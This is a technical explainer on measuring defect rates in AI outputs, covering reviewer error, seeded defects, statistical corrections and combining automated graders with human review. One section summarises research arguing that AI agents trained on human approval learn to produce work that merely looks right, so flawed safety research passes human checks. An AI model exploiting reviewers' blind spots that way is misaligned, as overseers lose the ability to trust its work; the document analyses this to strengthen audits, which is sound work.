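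Seeds also have to be rare, because people's error rates can depend on how often they expect to find a defect. If the developer puts all 100 seeded defects into one month's 1,000 reviews, the other 900 outputs contain about 18 real ones, and the defect rate reviewers see rises from 2% to nearly 12%. Spreading the seeds over five months, at 20 a month, would raise it to 4%. Adding five a month would raise it only to 2.5% but take 20 months.

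### Why rare defects are a special problem

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects against a noisy background. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, according to a review of the evidence in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

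Particular types of defect are even rarer than defects as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches. Players found an item in 92% of cases if it appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% if it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Differences between the items could explain some of the gap. Even so, reviewers may often miss an audit's most serious defect if it occurs only once in 1,000 outputs.

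*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis so far, covering 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so the results apply to defect rates like the one in the example. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. They therefore missed more targets and typically raised fewer false alarms, so in an audit sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise. (Psychologists also use "sensitivity" for the ability to tell targets from other items, which is a different quantity.) Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

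Studies disagree about how easily the high miss rate for rare targets can be reduced. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes high miss rates to quick responses and reports that they "can be readily abated", which suggests that reviewers should at least be able to go back and change a verdict. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to lapses of attention instead. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including paired searchers, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

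It isn't clear how well these findings apply to reading text. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some experiments where people sorted ambiguous items without feedback, they instead widened a category as examples of it became rarer. Judging whether a summary is misleading may be more like that sorting than like looking for a knife in a bag, and reviewers rarely get immediate feedback. So rare defects might make reviewers stricter rather than more lenient.

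A reviewer error rate measured on a test set where half the items are defective may not apply to an audit where 2% are. The same problem affects Hui and Walter's method, which needs two groups with different defect rates but assumes reviewers' error rates are the same in both.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback made them better at finding the Ts in the ordinary trials. When another group looked for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. If most seeded defects are invented citations, reviewers may get better at spotting those and not much else. The measured sensitivity would then be too high for every other kind of defect. The mix of seeds should roughly match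 the mix of real defects, as far as that mix is known.

### How well experts check AI-written work

Few studies have directly measured how well experts check AI-written work, and one of the clearest comes from medicine. In 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports. They caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. At a sensitivity of 30%, a reviewer would find six of the 20 defects in the running example, rather than the 16 found at 80%. This single study covered one kind of message, and planted errors may differ from real ones, but it suggests that 80% is not a safe default for expert reviewers.

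Several qualified people in succession can miss the same defect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer filed non-existent precedents without noticing, and the trial court then relied on them in an order that was later overturned on appeal. Fabricated references have also passed peer review at leading conferences. We know about these cases because review failed, so they don't show how often reviewers succeed.

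*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) took 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about instruction files for coding agents and checked whether three AI tools raised them too. The tools missed nearly all of them. Authors had acted on 71% of the concerns with known outcomes that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those the tools caught, so the missed concerns were hardly trivial. But the comparison can't show how many problems the human reviewers missed, because it counted only the concerns they had raised.

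### Random error, disagreement and shared error

Some mistakes are random, such as when a tired reviewer skips a line and misses an error they would have caught on another day. Extra reviewers help correct these mistakes. If three people with the example's error rates review each output independently and the majority decides, sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and specificity from 97% to 99.7%.

At other times, reviewers disagree because they interpret the standard differently. One counts a missing caveat as a defect, another doesn't, and each would give the same verdict on a second review. A vote would produce a label without settling whether missing caveats count, so the developer needs to decide that and add the answer to the written standard. Omar and colleagues distinguish between studies that need a single label for each item and studies meant to capture different perspectives. An audit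 usually needs a single label, but if users have different needs, a split verdict may describe the output better than the majority verdict does.

Errors that all reviewers share cause no disagreement, so neither voting nor a second review exposes them. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of five to 17 AI graders on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong 19% to 37% of the time. They warn that models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason.

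Pooling everything that several models flag can catch more errors, but it still misses some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where he had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. In another test, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from several models and matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

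Planted errors expose blind spots like these because the researcher knows where the errors are. With human reviewers, the hard part is thinking of the right errors to plant.

### When experts share the blind spot

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss the plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making more capable AI systems safe. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed for some tasks, so even careful reviewers would approve bad work.

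Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one, or combining several results that depend on the same assumption. Agents that learn from human approval on such tasks learn to produce work that looks right to people. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

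Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The agents also share training data and often the same weights, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated. Ten papers that rely on the same wrong assumption could look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The final safety assessment could then pass extensive human checks and still be badly wrong.

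A reviewer's sensitivity may depend on what produced the outputs, and it may fall as a model gets better at satisfying reviewers. In that case, reference labels would miss the same defects, because experts can seed only errors they can imagine, and adjudicators would approve the same bad outputs as the reviewers they are testing. The developer could then measure a sensitivity of 95% that doesn't hold for any of the most important defects.

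Most audits are probably less exposed. Many outputs can be checked directly, for example by testing whether code runs. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people judge some loosely defined tasks well, and that many current model errors are relatively easy to catch. They predict that AI errors will become harder to spot than human ones, but they base this on plausible mechanisms, not measurements.

A more hopeful response is to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how far that holds for alignment research, and they say existing methods cannot recombine the parts well when their errors are correlated.

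People also correct many mistakes eventually, through experience. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields but argue that safety research on very capable systems can't rely on it, because a dangerous model might be deployed before anyone found the error. A developer who audits customer-service answers is in a much better position, because later complaints and refunds will reveal some of the defects that reviewers passed, and those defects make good seeds.

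Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test that an auditor could adapt. In one, reviewers judge work from finished research projects whose results are already known. In the other, non-specialists judge work that a specialist can assess reliably. In both cases the reference label comes from better information than the reviewers had, so the test can reveal errors that all the reviewers share.

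### Choosing reviewers by results

Verified results also help a team decide who should review in the first place. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied this with AI models as the reviewers. In one comparison, two models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Each then read a third model's answers and could change them. The third model had 786 right to begin with:

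| Reviewing model | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two models had identical scores as test-takers, but one improved the work and the other made it worse. The model that made it worse also corrected more errors, so counting only corrected errors would have favoured it.

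To tell such reviewers apart, a team needs verified answers, which cost money. In Bui and Mai's audit, the team buys them one at a time and stops once no other option could still beat the chosen one by more than a set margin. The team skips questions on which all the options agree, because the answers can't change the ranking. On batches of 700 questions, with a margin of one percentage point, the audit needed about 223 verified answers on average. Checking questions in random order took 599, and the best simple order took 239.

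On new questions, the options chosen this way were 2.94 points more accurate than those chosen using the models' solo scores, with a 95% interval of 1.51 to 4.37 points. Collecting every verified answer worked about as well, so the gain came from judging reviewers by their final results rather than from the order in which answers were checked. There was no gain on a second task, which involved reading figures from small tables. The questions in the first task came from a set selected to produce disagreement, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

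Bui and Mai's last test compared two methods of choosing the figure to publish, using 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave different figures for only five reports. Bui and Mai recalculated those five from the source data and found both methods wrong every time, so the two were equally accurate overall. When they recalculated the other 43, they found that the figure both methods had agreed on was wrong in 35.

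## Correcting the audit result for reviewer error

In the running example, reviewers flag about 4.5% of outputs although only 2% are defective. A developer who knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can calculate the second figure from the first. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### From flags to defects

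Every flag is either a defect that a reviewer caught or a false alarm on a sound output. If *p* is the true defect rate, caught defects make up *p* × sensitivity of all outputs, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). By the law of total probability, the apparent rate *a* is the sum of the two:

*a* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

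*p* = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the 3% of outputs that reviewers would flag even in a month without defects. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's index or *J*, is how many percentage points the apparent rate rises for each one-point rise in the true rate. In the example, *J* is 0.77, so an apparent rate of 4.54% gives a corrected rate of (4.54% − 3%) / 0.77, or 2%.

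The error rates come from calibration items, which are outputs that have reference labels and that the reviewers have also judged. The share of defects in these items can differ from the share in the month's outputs. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%, and the correction stayed unbiased across that range. Three other ways of using the same labels became biased, including the one behind prediction-powered inference, a method for combining automated grades with human ones.

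The simulation assumed that the grader's error rates were the same in the test set and the audit. With human reviewers, the low-prevalence effect makes that doubtful, since people tend to raise fewer false alarms when defects are rare. Suppose reviewers have a specificity of 95% on a test set where half the items are defective, but 97% in the audit. The correction then subtracts the test set's 5% false-alarm rate from an apparent defect rate of 4.54%, so the estimated defect rate is negative.

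### Impossible and undefined results

Negative estimates also occur by chance when the error rates are right. In the example, the estimate is negative when there are fewer than 30 flags in 1,000 reviews. That happens less than 1% of the time if the true defect rate is 2%, about 23% of the time if it is 0.5%, and nearly half the time if there are no defects.

When the correction gives a negative rate, the usual response is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so any apparent rate below 3.2% was corrected to zero. But that threshold came from three false alarms among 94 pairs, and the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is weak evidence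 that the true rate is near zero.

With even fewer labels, the correction can be useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

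The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states as a condition of the method that the sum must not equal 1. For example, a reviewer who flags 3% of outputs at random has a sensitivity of 3% and a specificity of 97%. This reviewer flags about 3% of outputs whatever the defect rate is, so the defect rate can't be estimated from the number of flags.

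Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case at their own company, which runs an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so its sensitivity to these defects was zero and its specificity was 100%. With these values, the correction comes to zero divided by zero and gives no estimate. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model that graded quality had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. The gate itself had to be changed, because no statistical correction could make up for the missing connection.

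### What the correction costs in precision

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The apparent rate has a standard error of √(0.0454 × 0.9546 / 1,000), or 0.66 percentage points, and dividing by 0.77 raises this to 0.85 points. Even if the developer knows both error rates exactly, the margin of error is therefore 1.7 points, compared with 0.9 for error-free reviewers.

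Since the variance of an estimate falls in proportion to the number of reviews, the developer can express this loss as a number of reviews. The share of each review that remains useful is

*J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

This is 0.27 in the example, so 1,000 reviews give about as much precision as 270 error-free ones. Getting back to a margin of 0.9 points would take about 3,700 reviews.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, identify this ratio as the squared correlation between the true labels and the grader's verdicts. It also equals the Cohen's kappa of two reviewers who both have these error rates and make independent mistakes. Kappa is a poor guide to reviewers' skill when defects are rare, but it does show how much their reviews contribute to an estimate of the defect rate. (If reviewers share mistakes, kappa goes up and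 the reviews are worth no more than before.)

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Margin of error | Error-free reviews that 1,000 are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 points | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.0 points | 797 |
| 100% | 97% | 1.4 points | 393 |
| 80% | 97% | 1.7 points | 268 |
| 30% | 97% | 4.2 points | 42 |

In the example, false alarms reduce the value of the reviews more than missed defects do. Removing all false alarms would triple that value, while catching every defect would raise it by less than half. But very low sensitivity would reduce it even more. At the detection rate of the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages in Biro and colleagues' study, used in the last row, a month of reviewing is worth 42 perfect reviews.

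### When the error rates are estimates too

In practice the developer has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues add a term for each. With *n* reviews, *s* sound calibration items and *d* defective ones, the variance of the corrected defect rate is

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*s* + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*d*] / *J*².

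If the developer measured specificity on 200 sound items and sensitivity on 100 defective ones, the margin of error rises from 1.7 to about 3.5 points. The specificity estimate accounts for 76% of the variance, the sample of 1,000 for 24%, and the sensitivity estimate for less than half a percent.

Because there are 49 sound outputs for every defective one, an error of one point in the specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, while an error of one point in the sensitivity shifts it by less than 0.03. Testing a reviewer on 200 sound items gives only a rough estimate of the specificity. A reviewer with a specificity of 97% flags about six of them, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. If the rate were 4.5%, false alarms alone would explain every flag in the audit.

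The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also adjusts for small samples by adding about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the sample, adding one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, and shifting the centre slightly. In the example, the interval runs from 0% to about 5.2%.

The correction was tested on simulated graders, in most detail on one with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the two kinds of grader error cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time,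 but they were wide, at roughly plus or minus 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Choosing the calibration items

If the developer can afford a fixed number of calibration items, Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing them. With the terms converted, the ratio of defective to sound items should be about

*a*/(1 − *a*) × √((1 − sensitivity)/(1 − specificity)).

In the example this ratio is 0.12, so 300 items should include about 33 defective and 267 sound ones. The margin of error is then 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 100 defective and 200 sound items above and 3.9 for an equal split. Defective items are harder to find, so it helps that so few are needed.

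The developer needs rough error rates before using the rule, and Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with perhaps ten items of each kind. Ten sound items are too few to estimate a specificity of 97% well, since about three quarters of such pilots contain no false alarms. But the exact split between defective and sound items hardly matters, because any number of defective items from 14 to 33 gives a margin of about 3.1 points.

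With too few calibration items, the corrected estimate can be less accurate than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that epidemiologists have known this since at least 2003. In the example, the raw rate is 2.5 points too high, but it still has a lower mean squared error than the corrected rate if the developer measured specificity on fewer than about 77 sound items.

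Using Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues checked how often raw and corrected verdicts put the six models in the right order. With 10% of the labelled comparisons used for calibration, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in only 46%. With 40% used for calibration, the corrected verdicts were right in 75% of trials and the raw ones in 61%. For Gemini-3-Flash, a less accurate judge, the correction helped even with 10% used for calibration, raising the figure from 0% to 37%.

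The same method works for audits that sort defects by severity, but it needs many more calibration items. The developer has to know how often reviewers mistake each class for each of the others, which means twelve error rates for four severity classes, compared with two for two verdicts. In a simulation with six grades, Lee and colleagues found that the grader put too many items in the middle grades and too few at the extremes. The correction mostly fixed this but made the standard errors two to five times as large. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before correcting.

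### Rechecking only the flagged outputs

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from not knowing how many of the 45 flags are false alarms. An expert can find out by reading those 45 outputs, and the calculation then no longer needs the specificity. If the expert confirms 16, the confirmed defect rate is 1.6%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated defect rate of 2%.

| Method, with 1,000 reviews | Margin of error |
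| --- | --- |
| Error-free reviewers | 0.9 points |
| Correction with exact error rates | 1.7 points |
| Correction with error rates from 200 sound and 100 defective items | 3.5 points |
| Experts check all flags, sensitivity from 100 defective items | 1.0 points |

The 45 expert checks are well worth doing. They also mean that repairs and penalties fall only on outputs that really are defective. And they measure specificity on the roughly 980 sound outputs in the sample, so if the developer skipped the expert checks next month, the margin would be about 2.2 points instead of 3.5, provided the reviewers' habits stayed the same.

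The experts have to be reliable. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, they would report 19 defects and the estimate would rise to 2.4%. They also should not know which outputs the reviewers flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automated judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. Mixing the 45 flagged outputs with about as many unflagged ones would avoid the problem but roughly double the experts' workload.

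Expert checks of flagged outputs can't reveal the defects that reviewers missed. Gadrich and Katriel prove that one inspector's counts cannot separate the defect rate from the detection rate, and the same is true here. Sixteen confirmed defects could be 80% of 20 defects or 40% of 40. The developer still needs seeded defects or a second reviewer to estimate the detection rate. A hundred seeded defects are plenty, but if they are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated defect rate will be too low, and the one-point margin doesn't account for that error.

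### Repairing an acceptance plan

Grader error disrupts an acceptance plan because the plan counts flags as if they were defects. The chance of acceptance therefore depends on the apparent rate, so the developer has to put that into the calculation in place of the true rate. For the earlier plan, which reviews 132 outputs and accepts the batch if it finds at most three defects, the results are:

| True defect rate | Apparent rate | Accepted with perfect reviewers | Accepted with the example grader |
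| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.00% | 100% | 44% |
| 1% | 3.77% | 96% | 26% |
| 2% | 4.54% | 73% | 15% |
| 5% | 6.85% | 10% | 2% |

The plan now rejects nearly three quarters of the batches it should pass, and more than half of the batches with no defects. More elaborate plans have the same weakness. In *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes*, Thomas and Kumar (2023) studied a plan that also uses the results of earlier batches, and found that acceptance fell as inspection errors grew.

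To correct the plan, the developer converts the two quality levels to apparent rates and searches again for a sample size and a limit on flags. The acceptable level of 1% becomes 3.77%, and the rejectable level of 5% becomes 6.85%. With the same risks of 5% and 10%, the smallest plan requires reviewing 441 outputs and allows up to 23 flags. This is more than three times as many reviews as the original plan required, because the two apparent rates are closer together, relative to the noise, than the true rates.

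The running example's original rule, which passed a month with at most 30 defects in 1,000, must also be corrected for reviewer error. A true defect rate of 3% corresponds to an apparent rate of 5.3%, so the limit rises from 30 to 53. With the new limit, the audit wrongly rejects a month with a true rate of 2% about 11% of the time and wrongly accepts a month with a true rate of 4% about 17% of the time. With perfect reviewers and the original limit, those risks were 1% and 6%. Raising the limit rebalances the two errors, but only more reviews or more accurate ones can make both rare again.

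A plan adjusted for reviewer error is also sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed specificity. The plan with 441 reviews assumes a specificity of 97%. If the true value were 96%, the plan would reject a batch with 1% defective outputs 28% of the time instead of 5%. If the true value were 98%, the plan would accept a batch with 5% defective outputs 31% of the time instead of 10%.

Checking the flags also avoids this. If experts examine every flag and the plan counts only confirmed defects, the two levels become 0.8% and 4%, and a plan with 166 reviews that allows at most three confirmed defects meets both requirements. The experts would read only about 6 to 11 outputs per batch, depending on the batch's quality, which is far less work than 275 extra reviews.

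### Why a larger sample doesn't remove bias

All these intervals assume that reviewers make errors at the same rates in the audit as in the calibration set. If they don't, more reviews make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the developer uses a specificity of 97% when it is really 96% in the audit. The corrected rate then centres on 3.3% instead of the true 2%. With 1,000 reviews and no allowance for uncertainty in the error rates, a typical interval runs from 1.4% to 5.1%, which still contains the true rate. With 10,000 reviews, it runs from 2.7% to 3.9% and no longer contains the true rate.

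Shen and colleagues prove in general that when an estimate fixes the reviewers' error rates at slightly wrong values, its variance disappears as the sample grows but its bias remains. They also show that when failures are rare, a mistake in the false-alarm rate affects the estimate more than an equal mistake in sensitivity.

Reviewers' error rates can change when the outputs change, even if the reviewers don't. Suppose reviewers have a specificity of 99% on short answers and 95% on long ones, and the calibration items are half of each, so their average specificity is 97%. If long answers later make up 80% of the outputs, the average falls to 95.8%. A developer who still used 97% would estimate that the defect rate had risen from 2% to 3.5%, although the quality of the outputs hadn't changed.

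Fiedler measured such differences for automated judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. As a judge, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is barely better than guessing. On mathematics the values were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. Developers who compare two models often measure the judge's error rates once and use them for both. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. A developer who audits a new model with last year's calibration items runs the same risk.

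The remedy is to correct each kind of output separately, then combine the results in proportion to how common each kind is. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses. But each group needs its own calibration items. With 300 items and five groups, each group's specificity would be estimated from about 50 sound outputs, too few for the correction to be worthwhile, so two or three groups are probably the limit for a small audit. The best groupings separate outputs on which reviewers' error rates are likely to differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their automated judge was better at detecting faults within a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults spanning several turns of a conversation, such as an item missing from the cart.

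### Bounds in place of a single estimate

When the developer can't pin down the error rates, it is more honest to give a range for each and report every defect rate that is consistent with them. The lowest rate comes from combining the lowest plausible specificity with the highest plausible sensitivity, and the highest rate from the reverse. For an apparent rate of 4.54%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Possible defect rates |
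| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 97% | 2.0% |
| 60% to 90% | 97% | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| 80% | 96% to 98% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| 60% to 90% | 96% to 98% | 0.6% to 4.4% |

An uncertainty of 2 percentage points in specificity widens the range more than an uncertainty of 30 percentage points in sensitivity. These bounds leave out sampling error. With 1,000 reviews, including it widens the range in the last row to between 0% and about 7%.

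*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) bounds prevalence in early COVID-19 data, treating test accuracy as unknown and possibly changing. The bounds were still narrow enough to rule out some of the bolder claims made at the time. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) deals with reference labels that are unreliable, as they usually are when experts and reviewers share blind spots. Errors in the labels affect the measured sensitivity and specificity together, so some combinations of the two are impossible. Excluding those combinations gives narrower bounds than treating each range separately.

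Shen and colleagues' method is a compromise between bounds and a single figure. It uses the labelled items to set a plausible range for each error rate, then chooses the defect rate and error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. On two real datasets, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no such limits, and by up to about 30% when it also split the outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces a small bias, so it can do worse than methods without the limits in large samples.

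If experts check the flags, the developer can bound the defect rate without assuming anything about sensitivity. The 16 confirmed defects mean that at least 1.6% of the sample is defective. To get an upper limit, the experts also read a random 200 of the 955 outputs that reviewers passed. If they find no defects, the rule of three gives an upper limit on missed defects of about 1.5% of those 955, or 14 outputs, so the sample's defect rate is probably between 1.6% and 3%. This takes about 245 expert checks.

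Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the developer will release the model at any rate below 5%, a range of 1.6% to 3% is narrow enough, at least for this sample. If the limit is 2%, the experts have to read more of the outputs that reviewers passed.

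## Combining an automated grader with a small number of human reviews

So far only people have graded outputs, so the developer has learned nothing from the 99,000 that nobody read. A model can grade all 100,000 at little cost. Suppose this automated grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and assume for now that the human reviewers make no mistakes. In an average month the grader flags 4,540 outputs, of which 1,600 are defective.

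In two-phase sampling, the model first grades every output, people then review a random subset without seeing the model's grades, and the final estimate includes the human grades. As Kim describes it, many teams instead collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, check that the model's grades match those ratings, and then rely on the model alone.

### From automated grades to a defect rate

Score each verdict 1 for defective and 0 for sound. The estimator behind prediction-powered inference is

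defect rate = average automated score over all outputs + average of (human score − automated score) over the reviewed outputs.

In the example, the automated average is 4.54%. Among the 1,000 reviewed outputs, people find about 20 defects and the grader flags about 45, so the average difference is −2.54 percentage points. Adding this to the automated average gives 2%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the grader is bad. Over repeated random samples, the average difference equals the difference for the whole month, which is the true defect rate minus the automated average. Adding the automated average back therefore gives the true defect rate. If a grader flags everything, its average is 100% and the difference is −98 points, so the developer gets the human result back unchanged. If a grader decides by coin toss, the estimate is still correct on average, but the added noise raises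 the standard error from 0.44 points with human reviews alone to 1.6.

The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the reviewed outputs at random from the month's outputs and doesn't tune the grader on the human labels used to correct it. If the developer rewrites the grader's prompt until the grader matches the 1,000 human verdicts, it will agree with people more often on those outputs than on the other 99,000, and the correction will be too small. Tuning the prompt requires a separate set of human labels.

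### How much weight the grader deserves

The same estimate can be written as the human result plus an adjustment for luck in the draw:

defect rate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (automated rate over all outputs − automated rate in the sample),

with the weight *w* equal to 1. Suppose the sample happens to contain 24 defects and 52 flags. The grader flagged 5.2% of the sample but only 4.54% of the month, which suggests that the draw picked up too many bad outputs. With a weight of 1, the estimate drops from 2.4% to 1.74%. That is too large an adjustment, because most of the grader's flags are false alarms.

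The best weight is the covariance between human and automated scores divided by the variance of the automated scores. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this equals the defect rate among flagged outputs minus the defect rate among unflagged ones. In the example, those rates are 35% and 0.4%, so the weight is about 0.35. Using it brings the estimate in the unlucky sample to 2.17%.

| Method, with 1,000 human reviews | Standard error | Human-only reviews with the same precision |
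| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviews alone | 0.44 points | 1,000 |
| Combination with a weight of 1 | 0.57 points | 600 |
| Combination with the best weight | 0.38 points | 1,370 |

Unless the weight is tuned, using the automated grades gives a worse estimate than ignoring them. But the weight doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 0 and about 0.7 beats human reviews alone. The developer can estimate the weight from the reviewed outputs. This works well with 1,000 reviews, but 100 reviews would include about two defects and four or five flags, too few to make the weight much more than a guess.

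Kim uses a more general version, the doubly robust estimator from research on missing data. It replaces the grader's verdict with a prediction of the human verdict, and divides each reviewed output's correction by the probability that the output was selected for review. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right, and an auditor who draws the sample knows the probabilities. Predicting 35% for flagged outputs and 0.4% for the rest gives the same precision as the best weight. This version also allows for reviewing some kinds of output more heavily than others. (US officials use a similar adjustment on states' food-benefit error rates, after re-reviewing part of each state's sample.)

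### Why rare defects make the gain small

With the best weight and many automated grades, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ² is the squared correlation between human and automated verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.27. The same grader would be far more useful if defects were more common:

| True defect rate | Squared correlation | Worth of 1,000 reviews, weight of 1 | Worth of 1,000 reviews, best weight |
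| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.63 | 2,510 | 2,720 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 1,920 | 2,270 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 600 | 1,370 |
| 0.5% | 0.09 | 170 | 1,100 |

As with human reviewers, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed defects. At a 0.5% defect rate, fewer than one in eight flagged outputs is defective. At a 2% defect rate, raising the grader's specificity from 97% to 99.5% would make 1,000 reviews as informative as about 2,530 reviews without the grader. Raising its sensitivity from 80% to 100% would make them as informative as only about 1,650.

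### How many human reviews are still needed

Suppose human reviews alone would take *n*\* reviews to reach the precision the developer wants, and the model grades *N* outputs. Kim's variance formula, solved for the number of human reviews *n*, becomes

*n* = *n*\* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × *n*\*/*N*).

In her main case, the target is the precision of 200 human reviews and ρ² is 0.70. If the model grades 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. Grading more outputs can't reduce the human reviews below 200 × 0.30, or 60, so most of the benefit comes from the earlier automated grades. Grading more outputs also helps little when the grader is poor. For the precision of 100 human reviews, doubling the automated grades from 200 to 400 cuts the human reviews needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

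Because the running example has plenty of automated grades, the developer can match the precision of 1,000 human reviews with about 734. This saves roughly a quarter of the reviewers' time if the planned value of ρ² is right. Kim warns that a pilot study can overstate ρ², which leaves the audit with too few human reviews. If ρ² were really 0.50, her 65 reviews would be only as precise as about 126 reviews without automated grades. She suggests planning with a low value of ρ². This matters even more for rare defects, because a pilot of 200 outputs would contain about four defective ones.

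Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, derived rules of thumb from simulations and built them into a free package called evalstats. Under these rules, automated grades are worth adding when ρ² is at least 0.4, and a grader with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. By the formula above, human reviews gain at least two thirds in value when ρ² is 0.4 or higher, and at most a quarter when it is 0.2 or lower. The example grader falls between these thresholds, so whether it is worth using depends on what a human review costs.

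The package doesn't report statistics unless there are at least 15 human labels. That minimum applies to evaluations in general and is much too low for this audit. At a 2% defect rate, 15 random outputs contain no defects about 74% of the time, and the developer then can't tell how many defects the grader misses.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

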